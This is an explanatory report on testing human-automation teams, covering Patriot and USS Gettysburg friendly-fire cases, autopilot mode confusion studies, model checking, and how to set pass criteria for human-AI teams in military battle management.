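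The missing reply had two causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, which may not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the encrypted Mode 4 signal before take-off and found it working. The battery could also have queried the unencrypted Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

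The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The British board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence. A working transponder would have prevented the loss, as the board also said. But the battery's software treated the lack of a transponder reply as a sign of a missile, and the crew had little other information to check that classification against.

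In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, places more of the blame on how the Army used automation. He describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The engineers had adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where a track is much easier to misread. In automatic mode, its operators had few opportunities to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

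The British summary does not mention the automatic mode, and describes a crew that launched after the track had met every criterion. Hawley's argument fits the second loss better. After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. Then interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

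This was a case of mode confusion, because the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten. The precaution created the danger, since combining two familiar settings, standby and automatic, gave an ordinary order a second meaning. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. Thomas Ricks's news report of December 2004, reposted by the AI Incident Database, also describes an investigation that traced the loss to operators at two batteries.

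The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, with eight clear successes and one probable one. It called this a substantial success. But it also found that the largely automatic operating procedure, which suited heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for this war, in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The panel asked for more operator control, and for better links between air-defence units because a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

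Trusting the software was so dangerous because friendly sorties far outnumbered missiles. Even if the software wrongly labelled only one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, 41,000 sorties would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be false. Two of the 11 actual engagements were wrongful.

### What Patriot's tests had already found

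Two losses in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000. A trial of 1,000 friendly sorties under average wartime conditions would have had about a 5% chance of producing even one such loss, so testers could understandably have missed the problem.

Earlier tests had revealed the problem. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that Patriot kept targeting friendly planes on the test range. These tests combined real aircraft flown by pilots with a Patriot system operated by soldiers, but used no live missiles. Coyle said that with live missiles the soldiers would have shot friendly planes down. Hawley also reports that operational tests after the 1991 Gulf War produced some of the same kinds of incident. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that there had never been enough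 support for a lasting fix.

Hawley also wrote a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode. Twelve years later, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. The paper was unpublished at the time and this story comes from Hawley himself, but Coyle's account of the tests supports him.

Patriot also had poor results at intercepting missiles, a separate problem from misidentifying friendly aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the newest interceptor, the PAC-3, had gone through only four operational tests. Two of seven missiles destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. Those results gave the programme office an obvious reason to work on hitting targets first, but a better interceptor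 would not protect a friendly pilot whose aircraft the software had labelled as a missile.

After 2003 the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when operators faced unexpected situations they had not trained for. He wanted to keep the automation because people cannot handle a mass missile attack by hand. But he concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever formal authority the crew has.

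### USS Gettysburg: a crew that did not know its IFF had failed

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group. Its crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the group.

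The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, with heavy redactions. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training, too little cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not press their doubts hard enough.

Equipment did fail in the Gettysburg incident. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF failed intermittently and in several ways, including showing stale information and not displaying replies in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had been degraded for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it went down for about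 three hours that evening and came back more than two hours before the shooting. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

The people on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. Crew members had seen the faults, but the reports were not passed properly up the chain of command. The investigators wrote that the crew acted on "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports a related finding that people up and down the chain relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

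Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a working IFF set draws a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft and from no missiles. A missile is then 50 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply. If the set has failed, the crew gets no replies from anything, so silence is not evidence of a missile. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still treat the silence as a strong warning instead of looking for other evidence, such as the carrier's landing schedule.

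The crew's other sources of information were weak too. Gettysburg had no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, and the air-defence plan had not reached every unit involved. When the Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. People on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with its strike group. A strike group official said of their joint training, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration."

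The confusion continued after the first shot. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the crew had labelled a missile. According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain did not give an order to hold fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

The investigators blamed the cruiser's captain most. They concluded that his decision to fire was wrong given the "totality of information" available to him, and that he could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and his crew's weaknesses. There is a good case for blaming him. The IFF had failed repeatedly during the cruise, and a captain is responsible for making sure that reports of such failures reach the watch. He also had reason to expect friendly aircraft in the air, because he knew that commanders had reassigned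 strike jets to defence and had called his superiors to voice concern about it. The Navy relieved him in January 2025.

The same investigation found that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shooting, and that the captain's team was unable to help him regain an understanding of the situation. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the strike group's total risk. A Navy officer told TWZ that the software problem behind part of the IFF trouble ran "across the board", so another ship's captain could have faced it too. More equipment testing might have caught that flaw, but it would not have caught the failure to tell the watch about it.

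### Conditions for a joint test

Official blame is a poor guide to what needs testing. In 1988 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs called it "an absolute necessity" for a captain to rely on his team under pressure, and nobody found the captain of Vincennes culpable. In 2025 investigators faulted the captain of Gettysburg, whose team could not correct him. Both captains acted on a false picture of the situation that their crews had failed to correct, and a trial can recreate the conditions that led to each error. The friendly-fire losses over Kuwait in March 2026 cannot yet be compared with these cases because, without investigators' findings, nobody can say what part automation played.

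| Condition | Vincennes | Patriot | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or missing identity | Another aircraft's reply appears against the selected track | A friendly jet sends no reply, and a false missile track appears | IFF fails on and off, and nobody tells the watch |
| Poor communication | Crowded voice circuits and a renumbered track | One radio relay to headquarters, and an order with two meanings | Data link outages and an air-defence plan that not everyone received |
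| Other demands on the crew | A gun battle at close range | A minute to answer an apparent attack on the battery | Recent missile attacks, a helicopter landing and jets returning |
| Unfamiliar arrangements | Officers in changed posts | Automatic mode with launchers on standby | A ship that has barely sailed with its group |

Most of these conditions would be easy to stage in a simulator. Choosing them in advance is harder, though in the Patriot case Hawley's warning and the earlier tests had already pointed to several. A trial would also need plenty of ordinary friendly traffic, or crews would learn to treat every unusual track as an enemy. It should keep running after a wrong shot to test whether anyone notices the mistake, because the crew of the second F/A-18 needed someone to notice the first one.

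In the Patriot losses the automation was wrong, and training that only raised trust in it helped to cause them. On Vincennes, however, the console readouts were right and the spoken reports were wrong, so training that only lowers trust in automation could make that error more likely. A joint test therefore has to include some runs in which the automation is right and a colleague is wrong, and others in which the automation is wrong, without telling the crew beforehand which kind they are in.

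## How operators lose track of automation: surprises, mode confusion and late takeover

Airline pilots lose track of their autopilots much as the Patriot officer lost track of the automatic mode in 2003, and researchers have recreated the mistake in flight simulators to find out how it happens. Most of the evidence on automation surprises and mode confusion therefore comes from airliners, while the evidence on late takeover comes from a wider range of tasks, many of them done in laboratories.

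Mode confusion is a common cause of automation surprises, and an operator who has been out of the loop recovers more slowly from both. Testers still need to tell the three failures apart because their remedies differ. A clearer display helps an operator who missed a mode change, but does little for one who saw the change and didn't know what it meant. An operator who understands the system but has only been watching it may need more warning or a larger share of the work.

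### Mode changes that nobody commanded

Early automated systems changed mode only when an operator told them to. A modern autopilot also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or when the software steps in to keep the aircraft within safe limits. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a report for NASA, traces many surprises to these indirect mode changes. The same input can also have different effects depending on what the aircraft is doing.

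One example is an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered before. At that distance, the selection also switched the autopilot to open descent mode, which put the engines at idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

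Often the only sign of such a change is a short label on one of several displays. Pilots once had other cues, such as moving throttles and engine noise, but some newer designs have reduced or removed them. Designers are still proposing indirect mode changes. Some electric aircraft that take off vertically are hard to control as they slow from winged flight to a hover, so engineers have suggested an automatic hover mode. In the 2025 NASA paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues list a version that engages by itself below a certain ground speed, and warn that some versions could weaken the pilot's grasp of the situation and ability to intervene.

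Sarter and Woods measured how well pilots keep up with the automation by having 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737 trainer. Fourteen had flown the 737 in service, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers had already collected pilots' reports of surprises and built the flight around the situations that had caused trouble.

Just before take-off, researchers asked 20 pilots how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle pushes the throttles towards take-off power, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the throttles will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

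The pilots were describing what they would do, so the result measures their understanding and does not show how many would have lost control on a runway. Two said they would hold the throttles back by hand, which might have worked. But three pilots who had not used their knowledge of the autothrottle when describing their response could explain afterwards what it had been doing, so they would have passed a written exam.

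Later in the flight, the researchers cut the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The autopilot kept the aircraft descending at the same rate, and the glideslope indicator disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at that display. The researchers had not planned to time the delay, so they could not report a typical one.

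Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. A test of only those tasks would have found few problems. The pilots were also poor judges of what they knew, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Mode errors and surprises still occurred in aircraft with more capable automation. Sarter and Woods (2000), in the later study *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, observed them when pilots flew complete simulated flights in the Airbus A320, then one of the most automated airliners. The A320 also seemed to create more opportunities for pilots to step in late or not at all, possibly because its automation did more on its own and had more closely linked parts.

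### Looking at a mode without understanding it

These studies did not establish whether pilots failed to look at the mode display or looked and did not understand it. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an eye-tracking experiment that NASA, Boeing and the University of Illinois ran to find out. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers planted events that included a late runway change, a lost glideslope and three false changes to the mode display.

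*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes an event in which researchers put the autopilot into a mode that would hold the cruising altitude when it was time to descend. Four of the 20 pilots had the correct mode in place before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why.

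So at most seven of the 16 failures came from not looking at the label. A brighter label or a reminder to scan the display might have helped those seven pilots, but the other nine had seen the label and either did not take in which mode it named or did not know what that mode would do. With only 20 pilots, the share who would get it right in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

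Each pilot flew with an experimenter in the other seat, so the experiment did not measure whether a real crew would have caught more. Two pilots may catch each other's mistakes, or both may watch the same instrument. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews and noted that very little research had examined how crews monitor together. This gap also matters on a warship or in a Patriot battery, where several people watch the same tracks.

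In test data, a surprise appears as a logged mode change with no operator input before it and no suitable response after it. The operator may say nothing for some time and then ask what the system is doing, or press several controls in quick succession. Eye tracking adds useful detail, but a glance at the mode display does not prove awareness, since nine pilots looked at it and still did not descend.

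### Mode confusion as two diagrams that disagree

An engineer can draw an automated system as a state diagram, with a box for each mode and an arrow for each event that changes the mode. Operators rely on a simpler mental diagram, which is sensible because nobody could keep track of all of an aircraft's software while flying it. The simplification becomes dangerous when the two diagrams predict different behavior after the same sequence of events.

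Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analyses a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. A crew flying level at 2,100 feet received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the autopilot, which armed a capture function to stop the climb there. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture function because it was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the wheel that sets the rate of climb.

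That small adjustment took the autopilot out of levelling-off mode and back into a plain climb. The capture function was no longer armed, so the autopilot would not level the aircraft off at its assigned altitude of 5,000 feet. The aircraft climbed through that altitude at about 4,000 feet a minute and levelled off near 5,500 feet after the captain intervened.

| Event | State of the autopilot | What the pilot expects |
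|---|---|---|
| Pilot sets 5,000 feet | Climbing, capture armed | Aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet |
| Aircraft comes close to 5,000 feet | Levelling off, capture disarmed | Aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet |
| Pilot adjusts the rate of climb | Climbing, capture disarmed | Aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet |

The pilot's model has two plausible rules. The climb setting controls how the aircraft climbs, and the capture function controls where it stops. Both rules hold in the first two rows of the table, even though the autopilot has changed mode without the pilot's involvement. They fail only in the third. Rushby wrote the agreement between the two diagrams as a condition that should always hold:

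Pilot expects the aircraft to stop = capture is armed OR the autopilot is levelling off

After the last event, the left side is true and both parts of the right side are false. The only clue in the cockpit was one small window changing from "ALT" to blank.

The captain's first reaction was "Oops, it didn't arm," but it had armed and then disarmed itself. A tester who recorded only the captain's remark would have looked for a fault in the arming switch or concluded that he had forgotten to press it. Testers have to compare the remark with the log second by second.

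Two modes can also look alike on the display. In the A320, pilots entered a descent as either a vertical speed or an angle, in the same window. According to Endsley (2000), the crew of an A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute instead of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses less than 900 feet a minute.

A command that would have been correct in another mode is a distinctive sign of mode confusion in test data. The operator gives it promptly and confidently, and may repeat it when it doesn't work. Sarter and Woods saw a simple form of this in their 737 trainer. Five of the six pilots still in training entered a new target at least once without switching on the mode that would fly to it, then wondered why the aircraft did not respond. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so.

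### Searching for the point where the diagrams part

Model checking searches for such points automatically. The analyst writes the system's modes and the operator's expectations as two sets of rules, and states the condition under which they agree. A program then applies every possible event in every possible order. If it reaches a state where the condition fails, it prints the sequence of events that led there.

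Rushby's program found the altitude problem in about a quarter of a second on a 1990s desktop computer. He then tried a repair that other researchers had proposed after analysing the same case by hand. It kept the capture function armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. The program found that this repair created a new problem, because pressing the altitude-hold button would now disarm the capture function without the pilot expecting it.

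He fixed that, and the program found another fault. A pilot who pressed the capture button again to cancel it would find the aircraft levelling off anyway if the manoeuvre had already begun. The program reported no errors only after a third change. Each check took minutes to set up and less than a second to run. A simulator trial of each version would have needed new software and new crews, and might have missed the faults because no pilot happened to press those buttons in that order.

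The method can also test a display. Rushby modeled a forgetful pilot, whose memory of the capture setting could flip at any moment, and the program found numerous errors. He then added a light that showed whether capture was armed and a rule that the pilot checked it before each action, and no pilot action led to a surprise. Some displays cannot support such a rule because they show too little to predict what an action will do. Rushby credits Degani and Heymann with describing a real autopilot with such a display.

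The 2003 Patriot order is a small military example. Two battery modes and two launcher settings give four combinations. The officer expected that no missile would fire until someone authorised it, which is true in every combination except automatic mode with ready launchers. A model checker would immediately find the order that leads to this combination, but only if the analyst had included the standby setting that commanders added during the war. Testers therefore need to repeat the search when units change their procedures, even if the software stays the same.

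Real systems have far more settings, but 20 two-way switches give only about a million combinations. Rushby reports that such tools routinely examine tens of millions. He argues that searching all of a simplified model usually finds more problems than testing part of the real system. His evidence comes from computer hardware and communication protocols, where engineers do not have to guess what a human expects.

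The method's main weakness is that analysts have to guess the operator's mental model. They can't observe it directly, so they derive it from training manuals or expert advice. A result of "no errors" means only that the system agrees with that model. Rushby also warned that he did not know whether his simplified rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot.

Other failures are outside the method's scope. It does not show how often a dangerous sequence will occur, or whether an operator under fire will have attention to spare for a warning light. It leaves out what happens inside a mode, such as how fast the aircraft is climbing. It also leaves out timing, although in the MD-88 case a tenth of a second separated the automatic mode change from the captain's adjustment. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined the search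 with a simulation that runs over time. For a joint test, the most useful product is the printed sequence of events, which a tester can stage with real operators to see whether it surprises them.

### Taking over after a period of watching

An operator can know which mode a system is in and still take over badly. As Bainbridge argued, operators need time to learn the system's current state, and they may have little information to act on.

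Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this by giving people an expert system, a program that applies written rules, to help with a navigation task. After the program failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. The loss depended on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. This fits a point Neogi and colleagues draw from a much older report on air traffic control, that people are poor passive monitors but not poor monitors in general.

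*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (Hancock, 2014) used a task closer to combat. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulator while keeping the aircraft on track, monitoring instruments and attacking targets. Automation could do part of the targeting or all of it, including weapon release. The pilots responded more slowly on the monitoring task when the computer did all of the targeting than when they kept weapon release. The experiment was small and did not measure takeover after a failure, but it suggests that testers should score the operator's other duties as well as the automated one.

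### The trade-off between routine gains and failure losses

In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared two or more degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or continued into later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if every increase in automation went with a higher score, −1 if every increase went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no pattern.

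| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the operator took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operator's grasp of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine work but made failures harder to handle. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall farther. The finding on workload was the weakest because it narrowly missed statistical significance.

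The losses looked much worse when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In six experiments that crossed that line, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but the figure is fragile because only two of the six had measured that performance. If the pattern holds, it is an important warning for military buyers choosing between software that labels a target and software that recommends firing on it.

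The correlations also do not measure how large the losses were. The researchers recorded only which condition did significantly better, so a takeover two seconds late and one two minutes late could produce the same score. A programme therefore cannot use these figures to set a time limit for takeover.

An average score can hide this trade-off. Suppose that extra automation raises mission success from 90% to 96% when it works, and lowers it from 70% to 30% when it fails. If it fails in 2% of missions, overall success still rises from 89.6% to 94.7%. A tester who reports only the overall figure will miss the 40-point drop when the automation fails. The extra automation raises overall success as long as it fails in fewer than about 13% of missions, but an enemy who learns how to jam or deceive the automation may be able to push the failure rate above that.

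### Does the trade-off apply to experts?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the predicted trade-off with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator, and did not find it.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original pooled analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation) that the experiment had not properly tested the trade-off. Defenders of the effect accept that that analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning have gone further and questioned whether experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

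The critics are right that results from students on simplified tasks should not be applied directly to a trained air-defence crew. But a null result in one simulator is not strong evidence that there is no effect, particularly since realistic trials seldom have many crews. The 747 pilots were experienced and flew no other aircraft, but they still mostly failed to correct the wrong mode. Both sides' arguments give testers reason to make the automation fail in front of the people who will use it and measure what they do.

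### Software that learns

Most of this evidence comes from autopilots and expert systems, which follow human-written rules. It does not directly show how people supervise software that has learned its behaviour from data, including aids built on language models. Johnson (2025) treats the trade-off as established, citing the pooled analysis of older experiments. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings from research on partly automated cars. Some studies report that automation disturbed drivers' workload, while others report that workload stayed close to that of manual driving.

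Operators will probably take over late from learned software too, because the causes lie in the operator's work. Someone who passively accepts answers from a language model gathers no more information than someone who watches an autopilot. Mode confusion may take a different form. An autopilot has a limited number of modes, which an analyst can list and check for problems. But a learned target recogniser may perform well over desert and badly over snow while its mode label stays the same, so the operator sees no change.

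The National Academies warn that AI software can struggle with data only slightly different from its training data, and that operators may then have to take on new work unexpectedly. They call for research on how to test teams at and beyond the limits of the software's competence. Retraining can also change those limits while the screen looks the same, so an operator's experience with the old version may mislead them about the new one. A tester can check for this by giving experienced operators the updated software, without extra practice, on cases where the two versions behave differently.

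### What to record

Mumaw and Billman regard the operator's control actions as perhaps the best single measure, because a correct action usually means that the operator noticed and understood the problem. When the action is wrong or missing, other records help show which step failed. Testers can ask operators to say aloud what they notice as part of their normal crew duties. They can also briefly blank the screen and ask for the current mode, or test afterwards whether the operator knows what each mode does. Questions about modes may make operators pay more attention to them, so some runs should leave out these questions.

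Some operators will never notice the change, so they will have no detection time. Leaving them out of the average would make the team look faster than it is. Testers should separately report the share of all runs in which the operator never noticed the change.

| Failure | What triggers it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Automation surprise | The system changes mode without a command, or an indicator disappears | Time from the change to the operator's first remark or corrective action; whether they looked at the indicator; share of runs in which they never noticed |
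| Mode confusion | The same input does different things in different modes, or two modes look alike on the display | Time from the mode change to the operator's first correct statement of the mode; commands that would have been right in another mode; answers afterwards about what each mode does |
| Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity | The automation fails after working well for a long period | Times from the failure to noticing it, to a correct account of the system's state and to effective control; the same times for operators who had been doing the task by hand; performance on other duties |

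## Setting the pass criterion on joint performance

Before a trial starts, the programme has to decide what score counts as a pass. A more accurate algorithm can produce a less accurate team, so algorithm accuracy can be the wrong criterion even though it is easy to measure in a component test.

Suppose a programme is choosing between two algorithms that label aircraft tracks for an operator, who can accept or change each label. Algorithm A is right 95% of the time. Its errors look plausible, so operators fix only 20% of them, and they change 1% of its correct labels to wrong ones. Algorithm B is right 92% of the time, but its errors are easier to see, so operators fix 60% of them. They also change 1% of its correct labels to wrong ones.

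Team accuracy = algorithm's accuracy × (1 − spoil rate) + algorithm's error rate × fix rate

Team with A: 95% × 99% + 5% × 20% = 95.1%

Team with B: 92% × 99% + 8% × 60% = 95.9%

| Per 10,000 tracks | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the algorithm | 500 | 800 |
| Wrong labels the operators fix | 100 | 480 |
| Correct labels the operators spoil | 95 | 92 |
| Wrong labels that remain | 495 | 412 |

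The less accurate algorithm makes the better team. With A, the operators' work almost cancels out, since they fix 100 labels and spoil 95.

The team with B would lose its lead over the team with A if operators fixed fewer than about half of B's errors, or spoiled 2% of its correct labels instead of 1%. Both rates depend on how well operators can judge the output. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, made a similar point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He favoured starting with narrow uses of AI, because operators then have a good idea of what the results should look like and can check them.

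### What to count

The pass criterion should be based on the mission, which for an air-defence crew is to stop attacks without shooting down friendly aircraft. Correct labels help, but a crew can label every track correctly and still fire too late.

Some errors also have worse consequences than others. Suppose that 5 of the 495 errors left with algorithm A are friendly aircraft labelled as hostile, compared with 15 of the 412 left with B. If the programme counts each friendly aircraft labelled as hostile as 20 ordinary errors, A's total is 590 and B's is 697, so A now makes the better team. A ranks ahead of B at any weight above about nine. The programme therefore has to set the weights before the trial, or someone who knows the results could choose weights that favour one product.

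Another weakness of a weighted total is that enough small improvements can make up for a lost aircraft. The worst errors need their own limit, which applies regardless of gains elsewhere.

The criterion should also include time, measured from when the information reaches the team to when the team commits to a decision, including the time operators spend checking the software. A correct decision that comes too late to act on should count as a failure. In the example, operators change 572 labels per 10,000 tracks with B and 195 with A. At a minute per change, B adds more than six hours of work for the crew, which could matter during a raid.

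### Choosing a baseline

A score of 95.9% means little until the programme knows what the alternative would have scored. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which scored humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They found that the choice of alternative can decide whether a system passes.

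The experiments yielded 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, teams scored 0.64 higher than humans alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 lower than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

One of the experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. The team would easily pass a test that required it to beat people alone, but would fail one that required it to beat the AI alone. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 90%, so the team would pass both tests.

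This pattern held across the whole collection. The team scored 0.46 higher than the humans alone when the humans were better than the AI, and 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. Explaining the AI's output or displaying its confidence made no significant difference on average. A vendor who promises that such features will help operators catch errors should therefore have to demonstrate it.

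The averages cannot predict how a particular military team will do. Almost all the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, and the AI was older than today's models. Researchers also seem to have been more likely to publish studies in which the team beat humans alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high.

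| Baseline | What a better team score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators without the aid | The aid helps these operators | Whether the operators improve on the software |
| AI without operators | The operators' checks are worth having | Whether the team is better than current practice |
| The system being replaced | The change is an improvement | Which part caused it, and whether the new team is good enough |

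The system being replaced is usually the most useful baseline for a buyer, because the unit will keep using it if the new one fails the test. The comparison can unfairly favor the old system if crews have years of practice on it, or the new one if its developers are on hand to help. The criterion also needs fixed limits, because a small improvement on a dangerous system is not enough.

The AI alone is worth scoring even if law or policy requires a human decision. For a labelling aid, testers can often do this with little extra work by scoring the labels before the operators changed them. If the team does worse than the software, the operators' checks are lowering the score. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may still be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. A trial has to show that the operators do prevent such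 errors.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams build AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and choose how to respond to targets. In May 2026 a larger event, MASH, linked tools for three tasks that the earlier sprints had tried separately.

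| Experiment | Task | Baseline | Main published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible against a target | The same battle managers with their existing tools | Teams decided seven times faster, and software errors were on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Human-only teams | Software produced 10 plans in about 8 seconds, people 3 in 16 minutes |
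| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce full battle plans | Human planners | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of human plans |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | A crew's own pace a week earlier | One captain reported five or six taskings in the time of one |

The Air Force compared people with and without the tools, which is an advance on testing the software alone. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, says that battle managers in the first experiment worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then similar scenarios with the new ones. Because the new tools always came second, practice may explain some of the gain. Having half the crews start with the new tools would have helped to separate the two effects.

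Most of the published scores also describe the software, not the team. In DASH 1, the seven-fold gain in speed was a team result, but the error comparison was between machine answers and human ones. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the 97% and 48% figures for DASH 3 but no score for people working with the tool. It also stresses that humans would still make the final decisions, so the missing score matters most to a buyer.

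The team may not do as well as the software alone. Even if operators fixed half of the best tool's bad plans, they would lower its 97% score if they also spoiled more than about 1.5% of its good ones. In the pooled experiments, teams tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was much better than the people, which gives some reason for concern. But those losses came mostly from tasks with a fixed set of choices, and writing a battle plan is more open-ended. In tasks where people created something, teams did slightly better than either partner alone, though the gain could have been due to chance.

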